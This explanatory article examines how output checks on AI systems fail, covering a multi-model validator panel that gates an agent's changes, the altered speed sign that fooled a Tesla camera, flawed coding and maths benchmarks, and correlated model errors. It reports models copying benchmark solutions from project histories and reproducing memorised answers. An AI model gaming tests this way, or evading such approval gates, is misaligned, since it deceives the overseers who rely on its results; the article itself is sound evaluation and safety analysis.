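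The score determines the size of the panel, which had two, four or seven members in the tests. The members (validators) use different models and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. Each works in an isolated environment with a read-only copy of the relevant system data, so it does not have to rely on the agent's account. It then votes for or against the change. The system weights each approval by the validator's past reliability and by its confidence, which it adjusts using earlier results. The total must reach a threshold that rises with the risk, and validators in certain roles can veto a change.

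Only a separate program, the execution gate, can make the change. It checks that the right validators voted and that their digital signatures match this exact request and the current state of the system, so an approval for one change cannot authorise another. These protections are guaranteed if all changes have to go through the gate and its keys remain secure, but there is still some probability that the validators judged the request wrongly.

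He and Yu tested the design on artificial scenarios, some of them modelled on known types of incident. The main results cover 120 unsafe changes and 250 safe ones, with five trials of each:

| Check | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent reviews its own request | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel using different models and roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

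The mixed panel approved an unsafe change about twice in 600 trials. A panel with one model did no better than the agent reviewing its own request, although this comparison is not entirely fair because that panel used only a compact model. When the researchers gave the validators generic roles, the mixed panel's rate of unsafe approvals rose from 0.3% to 14.8%.

A third of these test changes were unsafe. If 1% were unsafe, as in the radiotherapy projection, and the error rates stayed the same, the panel would reject about 407 of every 10,000 changes, and only about 100 of those would be unsafe.

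The result also depends on how often the validators make the same mistakes. In a simulation where their errors coincided completely, the rate of unsafe approvals rose to 8.4%. He and Yu estimated this overlap by comparing validators in pairs, which they note can miss failures that affect three or more together. They also list as limits the artificial scenarios, changes in the models after calibration and the remaining risk of prompt injection. Two of the researchers checked the labels marking each change as safe or unsafe, and another organisation might classify some changes differently.

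The typical delay was 1.45 seconds for low-risk changes and 4.12 seconds for high-risk ones, which is acceptable for editing access rights but much too slow for routing network traffic. The average cost ranged from about half a cent to eight cents per change. Operators also need an emergency override for when the panel is unavailable. He and Yu recommend strong authentication, limits on use and a later audit for this override, because anyone who can use it can make changes without the panel's vote.

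## Which errors and attacks pass through both controls?

A wrong output gets through both controls if it is in the permitted set and the check accepts it. The check may accept it because the reference is faulty, out of date or missing, or because the model and the reference are wrong in the same way. Someone may also have tampered with the reference or a measurement.

### The worst permitted output

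A restriction does not make outputs right, but it limits how much harm a wrong one can do:

harm from the output in situation *s* ≤ the largest harm that any output permitted in *s* would cause in *s*

The bound holds for every model, however badly trained, as long as the restriction works. It applies to each output separately, so harm can still build up over many outputs, as in the tank. It also guarantees very little if a permitted output can be fatal, as 4 units of insulin could be before bed.

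The worst permitted output is not always the largest. If a patient's glucose is already far too high, the most harmful insulin dose may be zero. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, notes that stopping can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. According to the survey, nobody can judge a command's safety from the command alone, because the same command can have different physical consequences in different states. Designers therefore have to look for the worst permitted output separately in each situation.

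### A misread speed sign

Suppose a network reads speed-limit signs for a car's cruise control and can output only multiples of 5 from 5 to 85 miles per hour. The restriction rules out an output of 350, but a car on a 35 mph street can still receive a limit of 85. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 15 metres to stop from 35 mph and 90 metres from 85 mph, not counting reaction time.

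In 2020 the security company McAfee reported causing this error in two Teslas built in 2016. After a small alteration to a 35 mph sign, a camera from the supplier Mobileye read the limit as 85. Many people who saw the sign noticed nothing wrong with it. In a road test, the cruise control began to accelerate the car towards 85, and the testers braked well before it reached that speed.

McAfee also tried a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, and the error did not recur, although this testing was very limited. Tesla's newest cars at the time no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not appear to read speed signs at all. But many older cars with the affected camera were still on the road, and neither Tesla nor Mobileye had announced plans to change them. McAfee called the work highly academic.

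A permitted set that depends on the road would have reduced the danger. The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020) said one would hope the car knew that 85 mph limits are not routine. If the system allowed at most 45 mph on city streets, the worst misreading would give a stopping distance of about 25 metres. But a reading of 45 on a 35 mph street would still be accepted.

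A map can catch that smaller error too. If the map gives 35 and the camera gives 45, the monitor can reject the camera's reading and use the lower value. Mobileye told reporters that autonomous vehicles would not rely on sensing alone and that crowd-sourced maps would help confirm what the camera saw, according to Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020). But if the cars that supply the map's data read signs with the same network, they may all misread the same sign, and the map will then contain the error it should catch.

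### When the reference is wrong

A check against a faulty reference can reject correct outputs, accept wrong ones, or do both. In 2026, two widely used language model benchmarks with known answers turned out to contain many faults, although experts had reviewed both.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects. A model receives a description of a problem and changes the code, and a set of hidden tests decides whether the change is correct. OpenAI had chosen the 500 from 1,699 candidates, with three engineers reviewing each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second look at 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

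| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% |
| Tests cover functions that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`. That name was not in the description, so a working solution that used a different name failed.

OpenAI deliberately picked problems that its model found hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole collection. The faulty problems it found, about 82, make up at least 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so little room for improvement remained, and much of the gap to 100% came from the tests.

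Some models had also been trained on the answers. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning named the parameter and included details from the software's release notes, so its pass on that problem is poor evidence of programming skill.

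OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, as before, and others checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found this in 4.1%. Leading models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, the best model passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the total.

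FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had a larger share of errors. Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem before Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson introduced the collection in *FrontierMath* (2024). A second review of a random sample found that about one problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June and reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) that 42% of the problems had errors. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

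The reviews may have counted different things as errors, which would explain part of the rise from 5% to 42%. Reading and accepting someone else's solution is also much easier than solving the problem again from scratch, especially when a problem takes an expert several hours or days.

Errors in the reference cause a larger share of validation failures as the model improves. Suppose 10% of the stored answers are wrong and the model never gives the same wrong answer. A model that is right 95% of the time will fail validation in 5% + 0.95 × 10% = 14.5% of cases, and about two thirds of those failures will come from errors in the reference. For a model that is right 99% of the time, the failure rate falls only to 10.9%, and reference errors cause 91% of the failures.

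Developers can find many faulty references by studying the cases that good models keep failing, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. This method misses tests that accept wrong outputs, so developers also have to examine a sample of the outputs that passed.

### Out-of-date and missing references

A reference can go out of date. Suppose a town lowers a speed limit from 45 to 35 mph but the map still lists 45. If the camera reads the new sign correctly, its reading differs from the map and the monitor raises a false alarm. If the camera misreads 35 as 45, its reading matches the map and the error gets through.

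The insulin formula can go out of date in the same way. If the patient starts exercising regularly, one unit might lower glucose by 60 mg/dL instead of 40. At 240 mg/dL, with one unit still active, the old formula still gives two units, but the right dose is now one, because (240 − 120) ÷ 60 − 1 = 1. Two new units plus the active one would lower glucose by 180, to 60 mg/dL, which is below the healthy range. A network trained on the patient's older records would probably also recommend about two units, so its recommendation would pass the check.

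To prevent this, designers can set a date by which someone has to measure or confirm each reference again. A rise in disagreements can also indicate that a reference is out of date, if staff look for the cause instead of just loosening the tolerance. The new value must come from a fresh measurement of the patient's response, not from the network's own recent doses.

For new kinds of input, there may be no reference to check the outputs against. People often want a model for these inputs because they already have the answers for the others. Suppose a model gives 10,000 outputs. Of these, 9,000 are for familiar inputs, where 1% of outputs are wrong and the check catches 90% of the errors. The other 1,000 are for new kinds of input, where 10% are wrong and no reference exists. The check misses 9 errors on the familiar inputs and all 100 on the new ones.

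| | Wrong outputs | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| New kinds of input | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 190 | 81 | 109 |

The check catches 90% of errors where it applies, but only 43% overall. When there is no reference, the system could reject the output and use the fallback, which is safer but gives up the model's help where it is most useful. It could also check the output against a partial reference, such as a physical law, or take only reversible actions until a measurement arrives.

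Relying on references can also influence which tasks people give to a model. Epoch AI's collection of unsolved mathematical problems, which have no stored answers, includes only those whose solutions a program can check. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* acknowledges that this favours problems that ask for a concrete object or an algorithm. For a separate set of 68 problems, Epoch AI relies on Lean, so the formal statements have to be right. An existing project wrote 50 of these statements. AI wrote the other 18, and Epoch AI warns that they may contain errors.

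### Twenty-seven programs for one task

A second program or model can act as a reference for almost any input, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Engineers encountered this problem in *N-version programming*, in which several people independently write programs for the same task and the system takes a majority vote. With only two programs, the system can only compare their outputs. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Some engineers proposed testing programs in pairs and treating every output they agreed on as correct.

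The method works very well if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Students at two American universities each wrote a program, from the same specification, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the task with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and 27 programs did.

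Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 yes-or-no results was wrong. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would produce.

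| Programs that failed on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

Some pairs of programs failed together far more often than the total suggests. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from California, failed 936 times. Program 20 failed on all 323 inputs on which program 8 failed, whereas independent failures would have coincided about once in three million inputs. Comparing the two programs could have exposed program 8's failures only where they gave different wrong answers.

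About half of the 45 faults occurred in two or more of the programs. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. Several students calculated the angle at one point and checked whether it was zero, but forgot that the points are also in line if the angle is 180 degrees. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but can give the wrong result when the computer rounds numbers.

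Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Testing may also remove the unusual mistakes first and leave the common ones, as Melliar-Smith expected with flight software. Students wrote the programs, but inexperience does not seem to explain the overlap, because the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several of the shared faults. The programs were short, though, and all performed the same task. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless.

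Supporters of the method disputed the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The dispute is hard to settle for systems that must almost never fail. Engineers would need about three billion runs without a joint failure to show with 95% confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for independence are not strong enough to take it for granted.

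### The same experiment with AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Each of 23 language models wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 tests. The expected figure for 1986 in the table below comes from a blog post, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

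| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Average failures per program, in a million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Joint failures expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

Using different programming languages hardly helped. Shape of Code counts 426 inputs on which at least two Pascal programs failed, and 424 each for Python and Rust. Since the total for all the programs was only 429, almost the same inputs must have caused these shared failures in all three languages.

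Majority voting still improved reliability. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. If the failures had been independent, the average for a group would have been about 0.3.

That average of 131 failures combines two very different kinds of group. 11,844 groups had no failures, so the other 5,452 must have averaged about 416 each, failing on nearly all of the 429 inputs with joint failures. A group's reliability therefore depended almost entirely on whether two of its members had the same fault. An engineer who picks three programs at random has about a 68% chance of getting a group with no observed failures and a 32% chance of getting one that is no better than a typical single program.

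The two studies disagree about the cause. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to parts of the specification that are especially hard or ambiguous. Knight and Leveson, who used the same specification, thought that none of the shared faults came from ambiguity. If Ron and colleagues are right, a clearer specification might remove these faults, but writing more programs from the same one will not.

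### Do language models give the same wrong answers?

When two language models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this on two public collections of test results, one with 349 models and one with 71. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. In the smaller collection, when both were wrong, two related models from Meta agreed 97% of the time. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

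The study also found that when models are wrong, more accurate ones tend to agree with each other more than less accurate ones do. This makes it harder to choose a second model as a checker, because a more accurate checker makes fewer errors, but its errors are more likely to match those of the model it checks.

A high rate of agreement between wrong answers does not by itself show how many errors a comparison would miss. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a broader measure, which also depends on how often the models are wrong together. The researchers sampled five answers from each model on difficult science questions and paired every answer from one model with every answer from the other. They then calculated

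correlated wrong-answer agreement = pairs with the same wrong answer ÷ pairs with at least one wrong answer

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions once and each gets 20 wrong. They are both wrong on 10 questions and give the same wrong answer on 8 of those. The 2025 study's measure divides 8 by the 10 questions both models got wrong, which gives 80%. The 2026 measure divides 8 by the 30 questions at least one model got wrong, which gives 27%. Someone who uses the second model to check the first needs to divide 8 by the first model's 20 errors, because the comparison will miss 40% of them.

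The 2026 study also compares the result for each pair with the level expected by chance from the two models' error rates. This calculation accounts for how often other models choose the same wrong answer to each question. When one wrong answer is very plausible, many models with little else in common will choose it, and the comparison helps to separate this effect from a similarity specific to the pair.

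When all the models disagree with the reference, the reference may be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to a test of more than 12,000 questions. On 160 of them, every model's answer differed from the answer key. If the models had picked at random among the nine wrong options, the most popular one would have received about 23% of the choices. On one question, all 37 models gave the same answer, and on six more, 36 of them did. The researchers found that a flawed test could explain such agreement. Counting votes cannot distinguish a flawed test from a mistake that all the models share, so someone has to work out the correct answer.

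### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose two models each give a wrong output 1% of the time. The *correlation* between their errors, *ρ*, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models are always wrong on the same inputs. With an error rate of *p* for each model,

chance that both are wrong = *p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If the two models always make the same mistake when both are wrong, a comparison misses all of these errors:

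| Correlation | Missed errors in 10,000 outputs | Share of the first model's 100 errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 21 | 79% |
| 0.6 | 60 | 40% |
| 1 | 100 | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes missed errors 11 times as common as they would be with independent models. In the 1986 experiment, the correlation was about 0.59 between programs 8 and 20, and about 0.22 between programs 3 and 20, another pair from different universities. Many other pairs never failed together, so a designer who measures the overlap before choosing a second program can get far fewer shared failures than one who picks at random.

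### References that work on a different principle

Knight and Leveson advise against relying on chance to make programs different. They note that hardware engineers study how several parts could fail together and change the design to prevent it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in the software development environment would not do much to reduce the faults that cause correlated failures.

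It is more useful to change the method. Instead of calculating an angle, a checking program could test whether three points lie on a line by calculating the area of the triangle between them:

area = ½ × |(*x*₂ − *x*₁)(*y*₃ − *y*₁) − (*x*₃ − *x*₁)(*y*₂ − *y*₁)|

The area is zero whenever the points are in line, whichever point is in the middle. For the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), the area is ½ × |1 × 2 − 2 × 1| = 0. A program that measures the angle at the middle point but omits the 180-degree case will report that these points are not in line, and comparing its answer with the area will expose the error. Whoever writes the area check doesn't need to anticipate this mistake, because the area calculation doesn't require a separate case for it.

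A different method does not remove every shared error. If the radar gives a wrong position for one of the points, both calculations will use it. Designers therefore have to ask what the model and the reference still have in common:

| Model | Reference on a different principle | What can still mislead both |
|---|---|---|
| Network that reads speed signs | Map based on the road authority's records | A limit that the authority set or recorded wrongly |
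| Language model that writes code | Tests that run the code | The same misunderstanding of the task |
| Network that plans a radiotherapy dose | Measurement in a phantom | A wrong prescription |
| Network that doses insulin | Short formula | A faulty glucose sensor |

Backup parts in physical systems can be connected in less obvious ways. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that they may depend on the same software, communication links, calibration or power supply. Two temperature sensors calibrated against the same faulty thermometer will agree with each other, but both will be wrong.

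### Protecting references and measurements

An attack is more likely than an accident to produce the worst permitted output. If a network misreads a 35 mph sign at random, with all 16 other limits equally likely, only one misreading in 16 will be 85. An attacker who can influence the reading will aim for the most harmful value, so designers have to plan for the worst case rather than the average. Error rates from known-answer tests are of little use here, because those tests normally use inputs that nobody has manipulated.

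The restriction still limits the model's outputs during an attack if the attacker cannot change the permitted set. Those responsible for the controls should therefore protect the limits, the tolerance and the reference as carefully as the model. They can let only a few people make changes, require a second person to approve each change, and keep a separate copy to check against the one in use. In the speed-sign example, changing a single map entry could disable the check for that road without affecting the camera.

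*Machine learning principles*, guidance from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), asks designers to consider what would happen if a model's error rate suddenly rose and how they would notice. It warns that they cannot rely on the model to detect the rise, and describes rule-based controls outside the model as a common additional safeguard. The guidance also covers harmful changes to training data. If a model and its checker learn from the same altered data, both can make the same error.

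Test answers also need to be protected from the models being tested. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories. Developers can avoid this by removing solutions from files the model can read, keeping the answers private and replacing test cases from time to time.

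Measurements are harder to protect than stored references because they change constantly. A digital signature can confirm which sensor sent a reading, but not that the reading is right. Several sensors offer better protection. If three gauges in the tank read 86, 86 and 60 cm, a monitor that uses the middle value will still act on 86. But if two gauges are wrong in the same direction, the middle value is wrong too.

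Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, proves that the safety guarantee of a monitor with a verified fallback, as in the Simplex design, holds only if enough trustworthy measurements remain. Designers can prepare for this by deciding how many false readings the system must withstand and placing some sensors where outsiders cannot influence them. The monitor should switch to the fallback when the sensors disagree too much to determine whether the machine is safe. An attacker may then be able to stop the machine from doing useful work by causing such disagreement, so operators also need a way to find and replace faulty sensors quickly.

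## Can output checks take the place of an explanation?

Even when an output passes every check, the people who rely on it do not know why the model gave it. Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists disagree about whether those people need to know. The word "explanation" covers two things in this dispute. An *interpretable model* is simple enough that people can follow how it reached an output. A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate method that describes what an opaque model seems to have done.

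### The case for replacing opaque models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start. The main example is COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person, but three rules found by a learning algorithm were about as accurate on records from one Florida county. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

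Simple rules are also easier to apply correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. A defendant can check the three rules in a minute.

Rudin does not think post-hoc explanations solve the problem of opaque models. If an explanation matches the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and users cannot tell which those are. Even an explanation that matches every output can be wrong about how the model produced them. Most models that predict arrests use age and criminal record but not race. Because age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, an explanation could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race that the model does not contain.

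Other explanations leave out too much. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. The maps show which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them.

Rudin calls the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy a myth, at least for data made up of meaningful facts such as age or number of offences, though many people accept opaque models because they expect simpler ones to be less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on the same data differed by at most 1%. Understanding the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

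Rudin suggests a law for certain high-stakes decisions that would forbid deploying an opaque model when an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Even that could change decisions, because an engineer who had to report that a simple linear method had beaten a neural network, as in Yoo and colleagues' fuel-cell test, would struggle to justify the network on accuracy.

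COMPAS is weaker evidence against deep networks because it is opaque for a different reason, which is that its owner keeps it secret. Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could interpret it if the owner published it. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images and that interpretability is harder to define for them, but argues that designers can still build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

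### The case for testing instead

The philosopher Alex London argues that demonstrated accuracy can matter more than explanation in medicine. *Putting explainable AI in context* presents this as a reason to do without post-hoc explanations, and quotes London's view that opaque decisions based on associations are already routine in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Convincing explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

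London concludes that regulators should approve a model only for tasks on which it has passed careful tests, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe a case that shows why the exact task matters. A network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The prediction matched the records, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. But a hospital that used the network to decide who could go home would have sent away patients who needed urgent treatment.

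Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the effect of asthma. London replies that the network was right about the risk under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision. Both points are reasonable, but a known-answer test on the old records would not have revealed the danger. Someone had to notice that the records showed risk under normal care, which was not what the hospital needed to know. Seeing how the model treated asthma made this much easier to notice.

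Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods can describe a model's general behaviour but mislead people about single decisions, and that rigorous validation in many different groups of patients protects people better. Research on saliency maps supports their criticism of explanation methods. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* quotes Rajpurkar, a researcher on a 2022 study, as saying that the maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

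*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) finds that explanation methods are still unstable, often do not match the model's actual logic and have not had enough clinical testing. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations may make wrong predictions harder to recognise, and *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* says they may raise doctors' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged.

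Rudin and these critics therefore agree that post-hoc explanations are unreliable, but they disagree about what to use instead. Much of that disagreement depends on whether an interpretable model can do the job as well as an opaque one. When it can, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the opaque model.

### Does a reliable process justify a decision?

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) base the argument for testing on a philosophical view called *computational reliabilism*. On this view, doctors are justified in trusting an output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. For example, if a system calculates chemotherapy doses reliably, doctors have good reason to believe its next dose is right.

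Four kinds of evidence can show that a system is reliable:

- Developers have compared its results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Its results do not depend on arbitrary features of the model.
- Similar systems have a record of success or failure.
- Experts have assessed it.

The comparisons in the first item are forms of output validation, so output checks are central to this theory. Its formal definition requires only that a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that has been lucky so far. It sets no minimum level of reliability, so someone still has to decide, for example, whether one wrong dose in 1,000 is acceptable.

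Durán and Jongsma also argue that a post-hoc explanation only moves the problem, because doctors then need a reason to trust the second program that explains the first, and it may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to post-hoc explanations, but not to Rudin's three rules, which need no second program. Durán and Jongsma reply to Rudin that insisting on interpretable models may defeat the purpose of using AI. That depends on the task, and the Florida result suggests it is not always true.

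They do not reject transparency altogether. In one passage they call it necessary but not sufficient for establishing that an opaque system is reliable, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency.

More importantly, they say that a justified belief is not enough to justify an action. Suppose a reliable system warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both accept the warning and put the baby's safety first. Their choice depends on how they weigh the risk of infection against the risk of side effects, which no test of the system's accuracy can settle.

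Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, discuss this gap between believing a result and being justified in acting on it. They find some of the arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that several commentators questioned reliabilism as an alternative to transparency. Reliabilism has since spread beyond medicine. *From understanding to justifying* applies it to AI that evaluates forensic evidence, and notes that it tolerates occasional errors as long as the system is reliable overall. Such errors are harder to accept in a criminal trial, where one could lead to a wrongful conviction.

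Carter objects to arguments that rest on a good record alone, because they do not explain where the reliability comes from. Carter proposes constraining the model with existing knowledge, such as the laws of physics, so that people can point to the constraints as a reason to rely on its outputs. This gives output restriction a limited role in justification. If a network can only give insulin doses from 0 to 4 units, the limit explains why it did not give 40, but not why it gave 3 instead of 1.

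### Can a less accurate model serve patients better?

London has called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because patients may die if doctors use a less accurate test. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply that an interpretable system may serve patients better even if it is less accurate, since the benefit depends on what doctors and patients do with the output.

A hypothetical calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose doctors working alone are right in 80% of cases. An opaque model is right in 95%, but doctors distrust it and follow it only 40% of the time. An interpretable model is right in 92%, and they follow it 90% of the time. If their decision to follow a model does not depend on whether it is right, the results are:

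opaque model: 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 80% = 86%

interpretable model: 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 80% = about 91%

The interpretable model is less accurate but gives better results because doctors follow it more often. If they followed both models equally often, the opaque one would do better. The argument therefore depends on doctors' behavior, which hospitals can measure in a trial. Training and published test results might also persuade doctors to follow the opaque model more.

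In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote treats opacity as a problem only to the extent that it hinders two practical aims: making sure a model works in new settings, and helping doctors and machines decide well together. This turns a general argument about explanation into questions researchers can test for each system.

Recent reviews have not settled the matter. Cinà and colleagues (2025) assess seven of the main arguments about explainable AI in health care and find no straightforward answer. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation. A doctor who can reject a tool's suggestions provides a further check, but doctors do not always review those suggestions carefully.

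### When the lack of an explanation matters most

Much of the disagreement comes from people having different tasks in mind. Three features of a task make a large difference: whether there is a good reference to check the output against, whether people can undo an error, and whether the person affected has a claim to reasons.

| Task | Reference for the output | Can people undo an error? | Does someone have a claim to reasons? |
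|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling a data centre | Temperature limits and sensor readings | Usually, if they act quickly | No individual does |
| Avoiding another aircraft | For ACAS Xu, a complete table at the grid points | No | Investigators, after an accident |
| Dosing insulin | An approximate formula | No, only treat its effects | The patient, especially after an injury |
| Deciding on parole | None at the time of the decision | They can release the prisoner later but not give back the time | The prisoner |

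Output checks can largely take the place of an explanation in cooling, where mistakes show up quickly and nobody needs to justify each setting. Parole is at the other extreme. If a board keeps someone in prison, it never learns whether that person would have been arrested after release. Mistaken denials of parole therefore don't appear in the records, so even a long history of decisions is an incomplete test of the model.

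For an insulin pump, output checks can take the place of an explanation in some situations but not others. The pump must deliver a safe dose overnight, and an explanation on its screen would not help a sleeping patient. But if the patient has a serious overdose, the doctor needs to know what went wrong before turning the pump back on.

### What each can and cannot provide

A failed check shows that something is wrong but often not what. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of equipment. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word can predict disease even though it isn't a feature of the lungs. The network could therefore do well in tests at the same hospital. If its accuracy fell at another hospital, tests would detect this, but staff would still have to find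 the cause. A saliency map that highlighted the word could help them find it.

Output checks also do little to help people contest a decision. Suppose a parole board tells a prisoner that its model is right in 90% of cases. The prisoner has no way to show that this case is among the other 10%. If the board instead says that the prediction is based on the prisoner having more than three earlier offences, a prisoner with only two can use court records to show the mistake. The stated reason has to be the one the model actually used, because an unreliable post-hoc explanation could lead the prisoner to dispute the wrong mistake.

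Knowing how a model works can also alert people to failures that nobody has tested for. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this. A test of overall accuracy would not reveal the omission, but a judge who could read the model would see it and know to consider the crime's seriousness separately.

An explanation is not evidence that an output is right. The three rules show exactly why the model predicts that a 19-year-old man will be arrested, but they leave out most of what matters about his future. The insulin formula is completely transparent, yet it calculates too high a dose after hard exercise. To find out how often either is wrong, someone has to compare its outputs with what happened or with a better reference.

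An interpretable model needs the same tests and limits as an opaque one, because a person can follow every step of a calculation and still miss that a sensor supplied the wrong number. Understanding the model makes a fault easier to find and correct, but the checks stop a wrong output from taking effect in the meantime.

### What official guidance asks for

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment such as dams and water treatment plants. The guidance, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), recommends that operators establish "a known good state or thresholds for safe behavior", so that they know when to carry out maintenance or restore a system from a backup. It also recommends setting thresholds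 for switching back to systems without AI, for instance when the AI's outputs become too inaccurate or unsafe.

A known good state describes how the equipment should behave, so it is broader than a reference for a single output. Under the guidance, operators should also record inputs and outputs and learn in which conditions the AI fails. They should compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems, since staff who receive many false alarms may make further mistakes. The guidance also recommends limiting how far AI can control equipment without a person involved.

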